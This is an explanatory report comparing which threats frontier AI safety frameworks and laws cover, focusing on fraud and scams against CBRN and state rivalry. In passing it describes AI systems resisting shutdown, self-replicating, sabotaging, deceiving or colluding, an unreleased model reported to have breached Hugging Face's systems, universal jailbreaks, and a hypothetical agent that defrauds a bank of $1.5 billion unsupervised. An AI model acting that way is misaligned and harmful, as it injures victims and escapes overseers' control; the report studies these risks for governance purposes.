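# Which threat models frontier AI safety frameworks cover and which they omit

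## How a frontier safety framework defines a threat

A frontier safety framework is a published document in which a developer of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) states which severe risks it will assess in its models, what level of capability will lead it to act, and what it will do. "Frontier" means the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is called the Frontier Safety Framework.

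Most frontier safety frameworks centre on a conditional promise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example: if a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, its developer will tighten security, control access and monitor use in real time. A company's choice of tests therefore depends on which dangers it anticipated and who it expected to cause them.

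### From three company policies to twelve

The idea came from METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous abilities in AI models. In September 2023, Anthropic became the first company to publish such a policy, and OpenAI followed before the end of the year. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), published the next August, compared the only three detailed policies available at the time, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

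By then, governments had taken up the idea. On 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had negotiated. The UK government's press release that day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, lists Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates among the signatories.

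In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, companies each agreed to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in France in early 2025. They also agreed to assess their models before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training. Each company would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless adequately reduced, and explain how it chose them. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

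The Seoul commitments define "frontier AI" but not "severe". They refer only to "foreseeable use and misuse" and don't single out any type of attacker. They therefore limit frameworks by the size of the harm and leave each company to decide whose misuse to worry about. Governments were no more specific about attackers. At the close of the summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, and the examples in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* are biological and chemical weapons.

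Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks, ten of them from the original sixteen signatories. Companies revise their frameworks often. METR's *Published company policies* lists versions of Anthropic's policy from 1.0 to 3.4, including four dated between February and May 2026. The frameworks also matter more than they did because European Union and Californian law now refer to them (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025).

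METR found nine elements that recur across the twelve.

| Element | What it covers | Frameworks with it, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of ability that would pose severe risk and call for new safeguards | 9 |
| Model weight security | Protection of a model's trained parameters against theft | 11 |
| Deployment mitigations | Limits on access and on model behaviour that block dangerous uses | 12 |
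| Conditions for halting deployment | When the company will stop a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | When the company will stop building | 8 |
| Full capability elicitation | Tests that try to bring out everything a model can do | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | When and how often testing happens | 9 |
| Accountability | Oversight from inside and outside the company | 12 |
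| Updates | How the company will revise the document | 12 |

Nearly all of this is procedure. Fraudsters, terrorists and rival states are relevant mainly to the first row, because companies base their capability thresholds on specific scenarios about who might do what. Only the frameworks of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia lack such thresholds. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) searched the same twelve companies' policies for descriptions of attackers and found none in those three for either CBRN weapons or cyberattacks.

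### What a usage policy does instead

A usage policy is a provider's rules on what customers may do with its models. The provider is the company that runs a model and sells or gives access to it, which may not be the developer that trained it. AI companies commonly publish such rules with each new model and often close accounts they find being used for crime, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

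A usage policy sets rules for customers, while a frontier safety framework commits the company to testing its own model and withholding it if the results are bad enough. A usage policy can ban fraud and penalize it by closing accounts, but the ban does not oblige anyone to find out before release how good the model is at fraud.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes frameworks as an extra layer of scrutiny for the most severe, large-scale risks, added to the broader risk management policies that many developers already have. On that account, a risk missing from a framework may still get attention elsewhere in the company, but it has no threshold and no promise to stop attached to it.

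### Four questions

A threat model describes who could cause harm, through what access to a model, using which capability, and with what result. Developers borrowed threat modeling from cybersecurity and national security. According to the Frontier Model Forum, analysts may start from a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and work back to what a model could contribute, or start from what the model can do and work forward. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) divides a threat model differently, into the environment, the source of the threat and the capability.

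The actor in a threat model can be anyone from an amateur to a state intelligence service, but two categories matter most in the argument over scope. An ordinary malicious actor is a person or group, such as a fraudster or extortionist, without state backing or rare expertise, usually acting for money. National-security rivalry is competition between states in which the main danger is a rival state gaining or using AI capability. Frameworks differ considerably in how precisely they describe actors. Zhang found one that specified an attacker's education, budget and schedule, while others used only terms like "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them.

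Through which access? Someone who uses a hosted chatbot sends every request through the provider's computers, where the provider can refuse it, record it or close the account. The provider can also run know-your-customer checks, which verify who a customer is, and sometimes the purpose, before granting access. Three things weaken that control:

- An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter it. Users can strip out its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies.
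- Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. Those abilities can then end up in a model that the original developer does not control.
- A reseller passes customers' requests to another company's model, with or without permission. The provider may see only the reseller's account and not the person behind it.

All three are relevant to provider traceability, the ability to determine from a harmful act which provider's model was used and which customer account used it. A fraudulent letter, for example, does not usually show either. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists watermarking and model identification as techniques that can help researchers trace outputs if people use them properly and consistently.

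Company frameworks also tend to lack detail on access. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), many focus on what a model can do or is inclined to do, and are less systematic in covering the setting in which people use it.

A capability threshold describes a level of model ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. Crossing one leads to a further assessment of whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough, so a model that crosses a threshold may still be safe enough to release.

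Many thresholds depend on uplift, which is how much more harm an actor can do with a model than with other available tools. Researchers measure it by comparing a group that has the model with a similar group that has only the other tools. Zhang describes a March 2026 trial in which novices with several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity knowledge tasks as novices with ordinary internet search. That is a large effect, but making a weapon takes more than answering questions about biology.

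The answer also depends on whether a company compares its model with the tools that existed in a fixed year or with those on the market now, including rival models. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that comparing with current tools allows "risk creep", in which each new model adds too little risk to cross a threshold while the total keeps growing.

Frameworks set a high threshold for harm. The Forum describes this as severe harm to many people or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars, and notes that developers share no standard figure. For comparison, it cites Britain's National Risk Register, which classes an event as catastrophic if it causes more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage.

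### A novice with a pathogen and a ring with a chatbot

One example of a threat is a person with an undergraduate science degree who wants to make a biological weapon. The actor has no state backing or specialist training. He might get access to a model through a paid chatbot account or by downloading an open-weight model. The capability he needs is patient expert instruction, including help when an experiment goes wrong, and the harm could be mass death. This threat is fairly easy to turn into a test that measures whether the model gives people like him that kind of help.

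In another example, a scam ring uses a hosted chatbot to write to its victims. The actors want money and have no rare expertise. Their access is through one or more ordinary accounts, perhaps from a reseller. The capability is fluent, persuasive writing in the victim's language, sustained over weeks of messages. This use is hard to distinguish from what honest customers pay for. Each victim may lose a few thousand dollars or their life savings. The harm from one ring does not come near the Forum's bar, although the combined harm from all such rings might.

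The people in the two stories are similar. Neither has a government's resources, and either could be using the same product on the same day. The main difference between them is the answer to the last question.

### Two ways to leave a threat out

A framework can omit scam rings because its writers never considered that kind of actor. None of its paths to harm begins with a fraudster or an extortionist, so nobody asks what such a person could do with the model. Alternatively, its writers may have considered people with few skills and no state backing but judged the harm they could cause too small to include.

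A framework may cover crimes without describing who would commit them. Cohere's framework describes no attacker in the domains that Zhang examined, yet METR's summary of it lists malware and child sexual exploitation, neither of which requires a state. Conversely, Anthropic's policy mentions "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", which would describe many criminals, but it does so in connection with CBRN weapons.

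The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, offers a test for which harms are too small to count. It says that frameworks are especially valuable for risks with four features: the model adds something beyond existing tools, the damage could be severe and large in scale, there is a credible path to it, and it could arrive suddenly or prove irreversible. A scam ring that uses a chatbot to write to victims clearly has a credible path to harm. Whether the chatbot adds something beyond existing tools depends on how much it helps, since swindlers wrote to victims long before chatbots existed. The scam fits the other two features poorly. Its scale is small, at least if each ring is counted separately, and the losses come one victim at a time, which leaves the authorities some chance to respond.

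A harm that fails that test, such as fraud, may still be serious but better dealt with outside a frontier safety framework. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) places misuse and crime among the most pressing real-world concerns, and says that the conditions that could trigger catastrophic risks remain insufficiently understood. It still recommends setting capability thresholds in advance for consequences that may be widespread and hard to reverse, and recommends prompt response and containment for harms that are frequent and spread fast.

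The two omissions also call for different fixes. If a company did not consider the actor, it needs a better way of identifying threats. This is a known weakness, as Stelling and colleagues scored most of the twelve companies near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. If the company considered the actor but set the harm aside, identifying more threats will not help. It would have to lower its threshold for harm, or add up many small losses instead of judging each incident alone. The case for either change depends on the total losses from ordinary crime and how much a model adds to them.

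## What the AI companies' own frameworks cover

The leading companies' frameworks are most alike on biological weapons and differ quite a lot on other threats. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, while OpenAI has one and slowed its training in August 2026 partly because a model might have crossed it. Meta has listed mass scams as a possible catastrophe.

### Anthropic's four thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July. It deals with catastrophic risk, a term Anthropic uses for the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". The policy has four thresholds:

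- Non-novel chemical and biological weapons. The actors are individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. A model crosses the threshold if it can significantly help them make or obtain such weapons and use them, with serious potential for catastrophe.
- Novel chemical and biological weapons. The actor is a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programs. The model would replace a world-class specialist, of whom Anthropic thinks there are perhaps hundreds, and the harm would be comparable to COVID-19 or worse.
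- Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings. The danger here comes from the AI system itself. People rely on it heavily, it has access to sensitive assets, and it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
- Automated research and development. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. Anthropic wants protection here against every user, including those backed by "top-tier states", and against a developer's own staff, up to the chief executive.

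For each threshold, Anthropic separates its own plans from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its plan for weapons that novices could make is fairly specific. It will keep its classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous content), control which trusted users are exempt from them, and pay outsiders who find ways around the safeguards. The standard of protection against users backed by leading states is a recommendation to the industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

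Anthropic considers two main ways people could gain access to its models: using its products and stealing the weights. It does not list resellers or distillation. An earlier version of its safety policy committed it to protecting less capable models against distillation attacks, but Anthropic removed that commitment in October 2024 because those models had not reached thresholds at which they might be harmful.

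Anthropic's framework sets no threshold for cyberattacks or fraud. Anthropic says catastrophic risks are not the only ones it considers important, and refers to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts for other concerns. Leaving fraud to those is understandable. The lack of a cyberattack threshold is more surprising, since a large enough attack could destabilize global systems.

Anthropic could still assess cyberattacks without changing its policy, though the policy does not require it to. The Risk Report it publishes every three to six months must cover the four threats above "at a minimum" and explain how Anthropic chose the threats it assessed.

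### OpenAI: cyberattack in, persuasion out

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. That dollar figure is about ten times the one the Frontier Model Forum uses.

OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability, each with two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

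| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or produces a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or carries out novel attacks given only a broad goal |
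| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by cutting the time between model generations to a fifth of what it was in 2024 |

OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, which sounds much like Anthropic's science graduate. It associates this threshold with more frequent terrorism by "non-state actors". It compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021. This fixed baseline avoids the problem of "risk creep" that the Forum describes, because a new model's contribution does not shrink just because rival models have improved.

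The cybersecurity thresholds do not specify an attacker. At the High level, OpenAI worries that automation would greatly increase the volume of existing cyberattacks. The category therefore covers, at least in principle, an extortionist who breaks into company networks, even without state backing. It does not cover romance scams, because the scammer persuades victims to send money rather than breaking into their systems.

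OpenAI used to track persuasion, the skill scammers need most. The most dangerous level in its 2023 framework was for a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025, saying that persuasion did not meet its criteria for inclusion, which include a plausible route to severe harm, and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It said it would rely instead on its rules for users and on investigations of misuse. Its examples are political campaigning, lobbying and influence operations, and do not include fraud.

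OpenAI includes some ordinary crime in its Research Categories, which are capabilities it studies but has not yet given thresholds. One category is a model's ability to survive, replicate, resist shutdown and acquire resources. OpenAI's description of this category includes committing illegal activities that "collectively" cause severe harm, whether on instruction or on the model's own initiative.

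OpenAI accepts that many smaller crimes can add up to a severe one. It applies this reasoning to a model that sustains its own operations, but not to thousands of scammers who each have an account.

### The rewrite OpenAI announced in August 2026

Two events in the summer of 2026 put pressure on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. An unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Separately, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that another model, Astra, might meet the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the framework.

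OpenAI's own announcement that day, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), was less dramatic. The company promised to "evolve" the framework to bring together monitoring, alignment and security measures across training and deployment. It had already paused some training for two weeks, and its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, remained on hold.

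OpenAI's April 2025 framework appears to remain in force, supplemented by newer practices, and no third version seems to have appeared by early December. On 1 September, OpenAI still defined the Critical cybersecurity threshold in almost the same words as in April 2025. On 3 September it released Astra, its first model to reach that threshold, under the existing framework. On 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards during research, internal use and public release.

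The changes announced in August are mostly about containing powerful models during development. OpenAI did not propose adding fraud, or bringing persuasion back.

OpenAI does run some tests that involve fraud. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra responds more safely than its predecessor when a user asks it to carry out a harmful task, such as committing fraud. These tests measure how the model handles such requests, but not how much money it could help a determined fraudster make. They are also not tied to a capability threshold. A cybersecurity result contributed to a pause in training, but nothing in the Preparedness Framework would have required a pause if Astra had proved highly capable of fraud.

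### OpenAI's second framework, for regulators

OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal obligations, including those in California and the European Union. It sets a much lower bar for harm than the Preparedness Framework. The risks it covers include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident. That dollar threshold is less than a hundredth of the one in the Preparedness Framework.

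Whether the limit covers a large fraud depends on how "single incident" is interpreted. A scam operation that took $2,000 from each of a million people would steal $2 billion, well above the limit, but it could count as one incident or as a million separate ones.

OpenAI's four risk categories are cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It divides cyberattack capability into three tiers. The middle tier involves substantial help to "small organizations", which is probably the closest OpenAI comes to describing a criminal gang.

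The harmful manipulation category brings back part of what OpenAI removed in 2025, although the examples are again political, such as influence operations and election interference. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and has not set detailed tiers. It thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Monitoring may well work better for scams too, since a fraudulent message can look ordinary on its own.

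Loss of control includes anything a model does autonomously that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Oddly, this means the framework covers a model that extorts money on its own initiative, but covers a person who uses the same model to extort money only if the case fits another category, such as a large cyberattack.

The document also comes closer to provider traceability than the Preparedness Framework does. OpenAI says it may learn of a safety incident from users, regulators, the press or a review of activity on or off its platform, and that it then investigates the root cause. It can therefore work back from a harmful event in the outside world, but only if someone first suspects that OpenAI's model was involved.

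### Google DeepMind, Meta and a Chinese laboratory

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has thresholds for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. It also includes an exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control. The CBRN threshold concerns actors with low to medium resources. The cyber threshold covers help with high-impact attacks, whoever carries them out.

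Harmful manipulation was the main addition in that version. A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings, in a way that could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. This threshold is broader than OpenAI's political examples. A model that persuaded many people to give up their savings might qualify, if Google DeepMind treated personal finance as a high-stakes setting and the total losses as severe. But the company does not list fraud as a separate risk.

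In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta worked backward from catastrophic outcomes and asked whether a model would enable someone to bring them about. It listed three such outcomes for cybersecurity: the automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network, the automated exploitation of critical flaws in popular software, and widespread economic damage to individuals or companies through long-running, large-scale fraud and scams, such as romance scams.

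Meta has since published a second version of its framework, so the 2025 text is best read as a useful precedent. Meta included fraud while keeping its focus on catastrophe by considering the combined damage from many scams. Its biological and chemical outcomes involved people with low and moderate skills as well as experts.

In China, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute rather than a commercial developer, published a framework with the Beijing organization Concordia AI in July 2025. The laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* then applied it by testing models in seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication, and collusion between models. The tests used "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" as limits not to be crossed. No model crossed a red line, but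 most crossed the yellow line for persuasion because they were effective at changing people's views. The seven areas have much in common with those in the American companies' frameworks, although persuasion is more prominent than it is at OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Cohere and Nvidia start somewhere else

Cohere sells models mainly to businesses, and its framework starts from what could go wrong in a customer's work. It covers malicious uses, such as malware and child sexual exploitation, as well as harms that can occur without a malicious user, such as insecure code or discriminatory outputs.

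Nvidia scores a model by its capabilities, its intended use and how independently it acts. The hazards it considers include persuasion and unlawful discrimination on a large scale, as well as cyberattacks and CBRN weapons.

Both companies therefore pay more attention to everyday harm than Anthropic or OpenAI do. But neither framework has capability thresholds, so their wider scope is less useful than it sounds. A release decision at Anthropic based on weapons risk would make little difference to a fraudster, but it is hard to say what finding about fraud would stop a release at Cohere.

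### Who and what the main frameworks cover

The table compares the frameworks that describe an actor or a route to severe harm in some detail. "Partly" under fraud means that a related category could include some fraud. Under traceability, it means that the company has some way to detect or investigate misuse, but no general way to trace a harmful act back to a provider and an account.

| Framework | Actor | Access route | Harm | Fraud | Traceability |
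|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | People with basic technical backgrounds, well-resourced teams, state-backed users, insiders, AI systems | Company products, stolen weights, internal access | Catastrophe, including weapons and sabotage | Absent: the policy leaves other concerns to the usage policy and societal research | Partly: detecting and acting on usage policy violations |
| OpenAI Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Novices, experts, unspecified cyber attackers, AI systems | Deployed models, released or stolen weights | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Partly: illegal activities that "collectively" cause severe harm, in a Research Category | Partly: usage monitoring to "stop or catch malicious users" |
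| OpenAI Frontier Governance Framework | Novices, experts, small organizations, AI systems | Deployed models, stolen weights, some internal use | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident | Partly: extortion or theft by an autonomous model | Partly: review of "on- or off-platform activity" and investigation of root causes |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Actors with low to medium resources, unspecified cyber attackers, AI systems | Deployed models, stolen weights | Severe harm, with no single figure | Partly: harmful manipulation in high-stakes settings | Partly: account moderation and user verification |
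| Meta, February 2025 | People with low, moderate or high skills, scammers | Hosted models, published weights | Catastrophic outcomes, including widespread economic damage | Covered: large-scale fraud and scams | Absent: published weights leave no account to trace |

The traceability column is more favorable to the companies than it may appear. A company's monitoring can catch a customer who misuses its service, but it does not help much if the customer is a reseller or if someone has moved the work to an open-weight model. OpenAI treats releasing weights as a change that can require a new assessment, but that assessment happens before release.

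### SaferAI's assessment

Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve company frameworks for SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. They used 65 criteria drawn from practice in safety-critical industries, grouped into identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them and governing the process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best of the twelve frameworks on every criterion would still score only 52%.

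These scores rate published documents, so a company that does more than it publishes would score badly. They also predate Anthropic's comprehensive rewrite of its framework in February 2026. Still, companies generally did not quantify how much risk they would tolerate or specify the capability levels at which they would pause development.

SaferAI assessed how companies identify risks by checking whether they cover the risks known from research and justify any they leave out, run open-ended tests for dangers nobody has thought of, and work out step by step how each risk could lead to harm.

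Fraud is a well-known risk, so the search for unknown risks, on which most companies scored near zero, has little to do with it. Whether a company explains why it left fraud out matters more. OpenAI gave reasons for dropping persuasion, and readers can dispute them. Anthropic says only that it wants to keep its policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritizes most. This explains the general approach but doesn't show whether Anthropic ever estimated the total harm from AI-assisted scams.

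### Are the frameworks built around rivalry between states?

The AI companies' frameworks mostly do not limit misuse to attacks by states. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have weapons thresholds that begin with people who have limited skills or resources. OpenAI's tracked thresholds involve novices, experts and unspecified attackers, but none requires the attacker to be a state. The harm OpenAI names for the novice threshold is terrorism by non-state actors.

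Anthropic's framework used to refer to states more directly. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" develop CBRN weapons, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). The July 2026 version refers instead to a well-resourced team, which either a state or a wealthy terrorist group could assemble.

Anthropic made a similar judgment in May 2025, when it excluded insiders working for a state from the threats one of its security standards had to withstand. It said the weapons threat at that level came from large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model. In its view, a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets around a model's safeguards, was more likely to give them that access than theft of the weights.

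Rivalry between governments is much more visible in Anthropic's threshold for automated research. The company worries about threats to international security and "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power", and it recommends much stronger protection of model weights, including against theft by states. The critics have a point about this threshold, but the policy also covers a science graduate with a pathogen, so it is clearly not limited to rival governments. It omits scammers, even those working for a foreign intelligence service, because Anthropic reserves its thresholds for catastrophe.

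## What California, New York and the European Union require

Anthropic and OpenAI chose which harms their frameworks would cover. Lawmakers have since written their own definitions, which include some fraud that the companies' main frameworks omit, but not the kind scam rings commit.

### What is in force in December 2026

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025 after vetoing a stricter 2024 bill, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

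The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of the most advanced models since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission describes technical discussions with companies as its "first tool of choice".

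Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes.

More requirements may follow. In November 2026, California proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

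### SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk

SB 53 requires large developers to write a framework, publish it and follow it. They can set their own capability thresholds, but the law defines the danger that the thresholds must address. In the text archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to either of these results:

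- death or serious injury for more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in property damage or loss

The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
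- evades the control of its developer or user

The law specifies that theft includes "theft by false pretense", which means obtaining someone's property by deceiving them, as many scams do. California's definition of catastrophe therefore covers fraud, but only when a model commits it without meaningful supervision.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework evidently takes its figures and its odd treatment of extortion from this definition.

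The condition about supervision also applies to cyberattacks. If extortionists steer a model through a break-in, the attack falls outside the definition, even if the losses exceed $1 billion. Weapons are the only area in which SB 53 plainly covers a person misusing a model. The definition specifies no type of attacker there, so it covers a science graduate as well as someone working for a foreign government.

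The law also excludes harms from information a model provides if people can find that information in much the same form somewhere other than another foundation model. A developer therefore cannot excuse its model's weapons advice by showing that a rival chatbot gives the same advice. This rule avoids the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum described. The law also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and it does not count a fall in the value of a company's shares as lost property.

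SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers of such models must publish a framework only if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. On a plain reading, a smaller model trained by distillation could fall outside the law even if it had many of a frontier model's abilities.

### Two thefts under SB 53

Suppose a scam ring uses a hosted chatbot to take $2,000 from each of 750,000 people over two years, for a total of $1.5 billion. The ring's members choose the victims, read the replies and move the money.

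Now suppose someone tells an AI agent (a model that can carry out long tasks using other software) to make money, then stops paying attention. The agent poses as a bank's trading partner and persuades the bank to transfer $1.5 billion in one operation. Both thefts involve a model large enough for SB 53 to cover.

| Condition in SB 53 | Scam ring | Autonomous agent |
|---|---|---|
| More than $1 billion in lost property | Met only if the thefts count together | Met: property can be intangible, such as money in an account |
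| A single incident | Doubtful: there are 750,000 victims, and the law does not define "incident" | Met: one deception and one transfer |
| Material contribution by the model | Disputable: the ring might have managed without it | Met: the model carried out the theft |
| One of the listed kinds of conduct | Not met: people supervise the model, which neither helps with a weapon nor escapes control | Met: unsupervised theft by false pretense |
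| Result | Outside the law | Inside the law |

The law would not cover the ring even if a court treated its two years of thefts as a single incident, because the ring's members supervise the model. To cover it, California would have to change the list of conduct and clarify that many small losses can be counted together.

Both results could change with the amount of human supervision. If the ring left whole conversations to AI agents and only collected the money, the state could argue that no meaningful human oversight remained, though it would still have to show that the thefts were a single incident. If a thief watched the agent deceive the bank and could step in at any time, the law would probably not cover that theft, even though the bank would lose the same amount and the model would need much the same abilities.

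SB 53 requires the developer to describe how it sets and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it applies safeguards. It does not require a particular test, even for the unsupervised agent. The developer would have to report such a theft to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The state's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if the developer failed to report the theft or follow its own framework, but not for the theft itself.

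### New York's law gives the same answers

The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same figures, single-incident condition and three kinds of conduct as California's law, including theft by false pretense. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, too, the two states define catastrophic risk the same way. From January 2027, New York's law will therefore cover the unsupervised agent but not the scam ring, for the same reasons as California's.

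The main differences are in enforcement. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once they determine, or have enough information to reasonably believe, that one has happened. Fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement, renew it every two years and help pay for a new oversight office.

That office will be part of the state's Department of Financial Services. The RAISE Act gives it no duty to look at scams below the catastrophic threshold, although a financial regulator seems a natural place to deal with fraud. The act also preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else, possibly the person who started the agent, was responsible for the harm.

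### Europe's four risks, and a search for others

The AI Act's obligations for the most advanced models concern "systemic risk". To qualify, a risk must be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. The law does not define systemic risk by a number of deaths or a sum of money.

The details are in a voluntary code that companies can use to show they comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among its signatories, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The safety chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, requires signatories to assess four risks in every case:

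- CBRN attacks or accidents, including those that become possible because a model makes weapons easier to obtain.
- Loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical systems.
- Harmful manipulation, which means using persuasion, deception or personalized targeting to distort the behavior or beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers.

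Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. They first compile a list of possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Under the Code, they must draw on examples that include economic security, privacy and illegal content. They must also consider evidence from past incidents and from monitoring the model after release.

Under the Code, the company then analyzes each possible risk. It considers whether the risk grows with the model's capabilities or number of users, how fast it could develop, whether it could set off other risks, whether it would be hard to reverse, and whether a few people could cause disproportionate harm. Possible sources of risk include the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors. Finally, the company decides which risks are systemic.

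This procedure is better for finding an overlooked threat than anything in SB 53. A signatory must describe its search in a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. But the public may see only a summary, so outsiders may never learn why a company decided that fraud was not a systemic risk.

If a company identifies a systemic risk, it must write scenarios for it, estimate its probability and severity, and define an acceptable level. For the four specified risks, it must set measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities. It may proceed with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. SB 53 has no equivalent rule against releasing a model whose risks are too high.

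Like SB 53, the Code does not focus on rival states. The attacker it describes in most detail is a non-state group trying to steal a model, comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. Companies must protect against such groups, insiders and any other attackers they expect.

### The same thefts in Europe

The scam ring is a harder case in Europe than in California. It involves no break-in, so it is not cyber offence, but it is closer to harmful manipulation. The Code particularly emphasises manipulation that takes place over many exchanges and that people cannot reasonably detect, and a romance scam works much like this. The ring also deceives 750,000 people, which might count as targeting a large population. But the Code's stated concern is that such capabilities could undermine democracy and fundamental rights, and it does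 not mention fraud.

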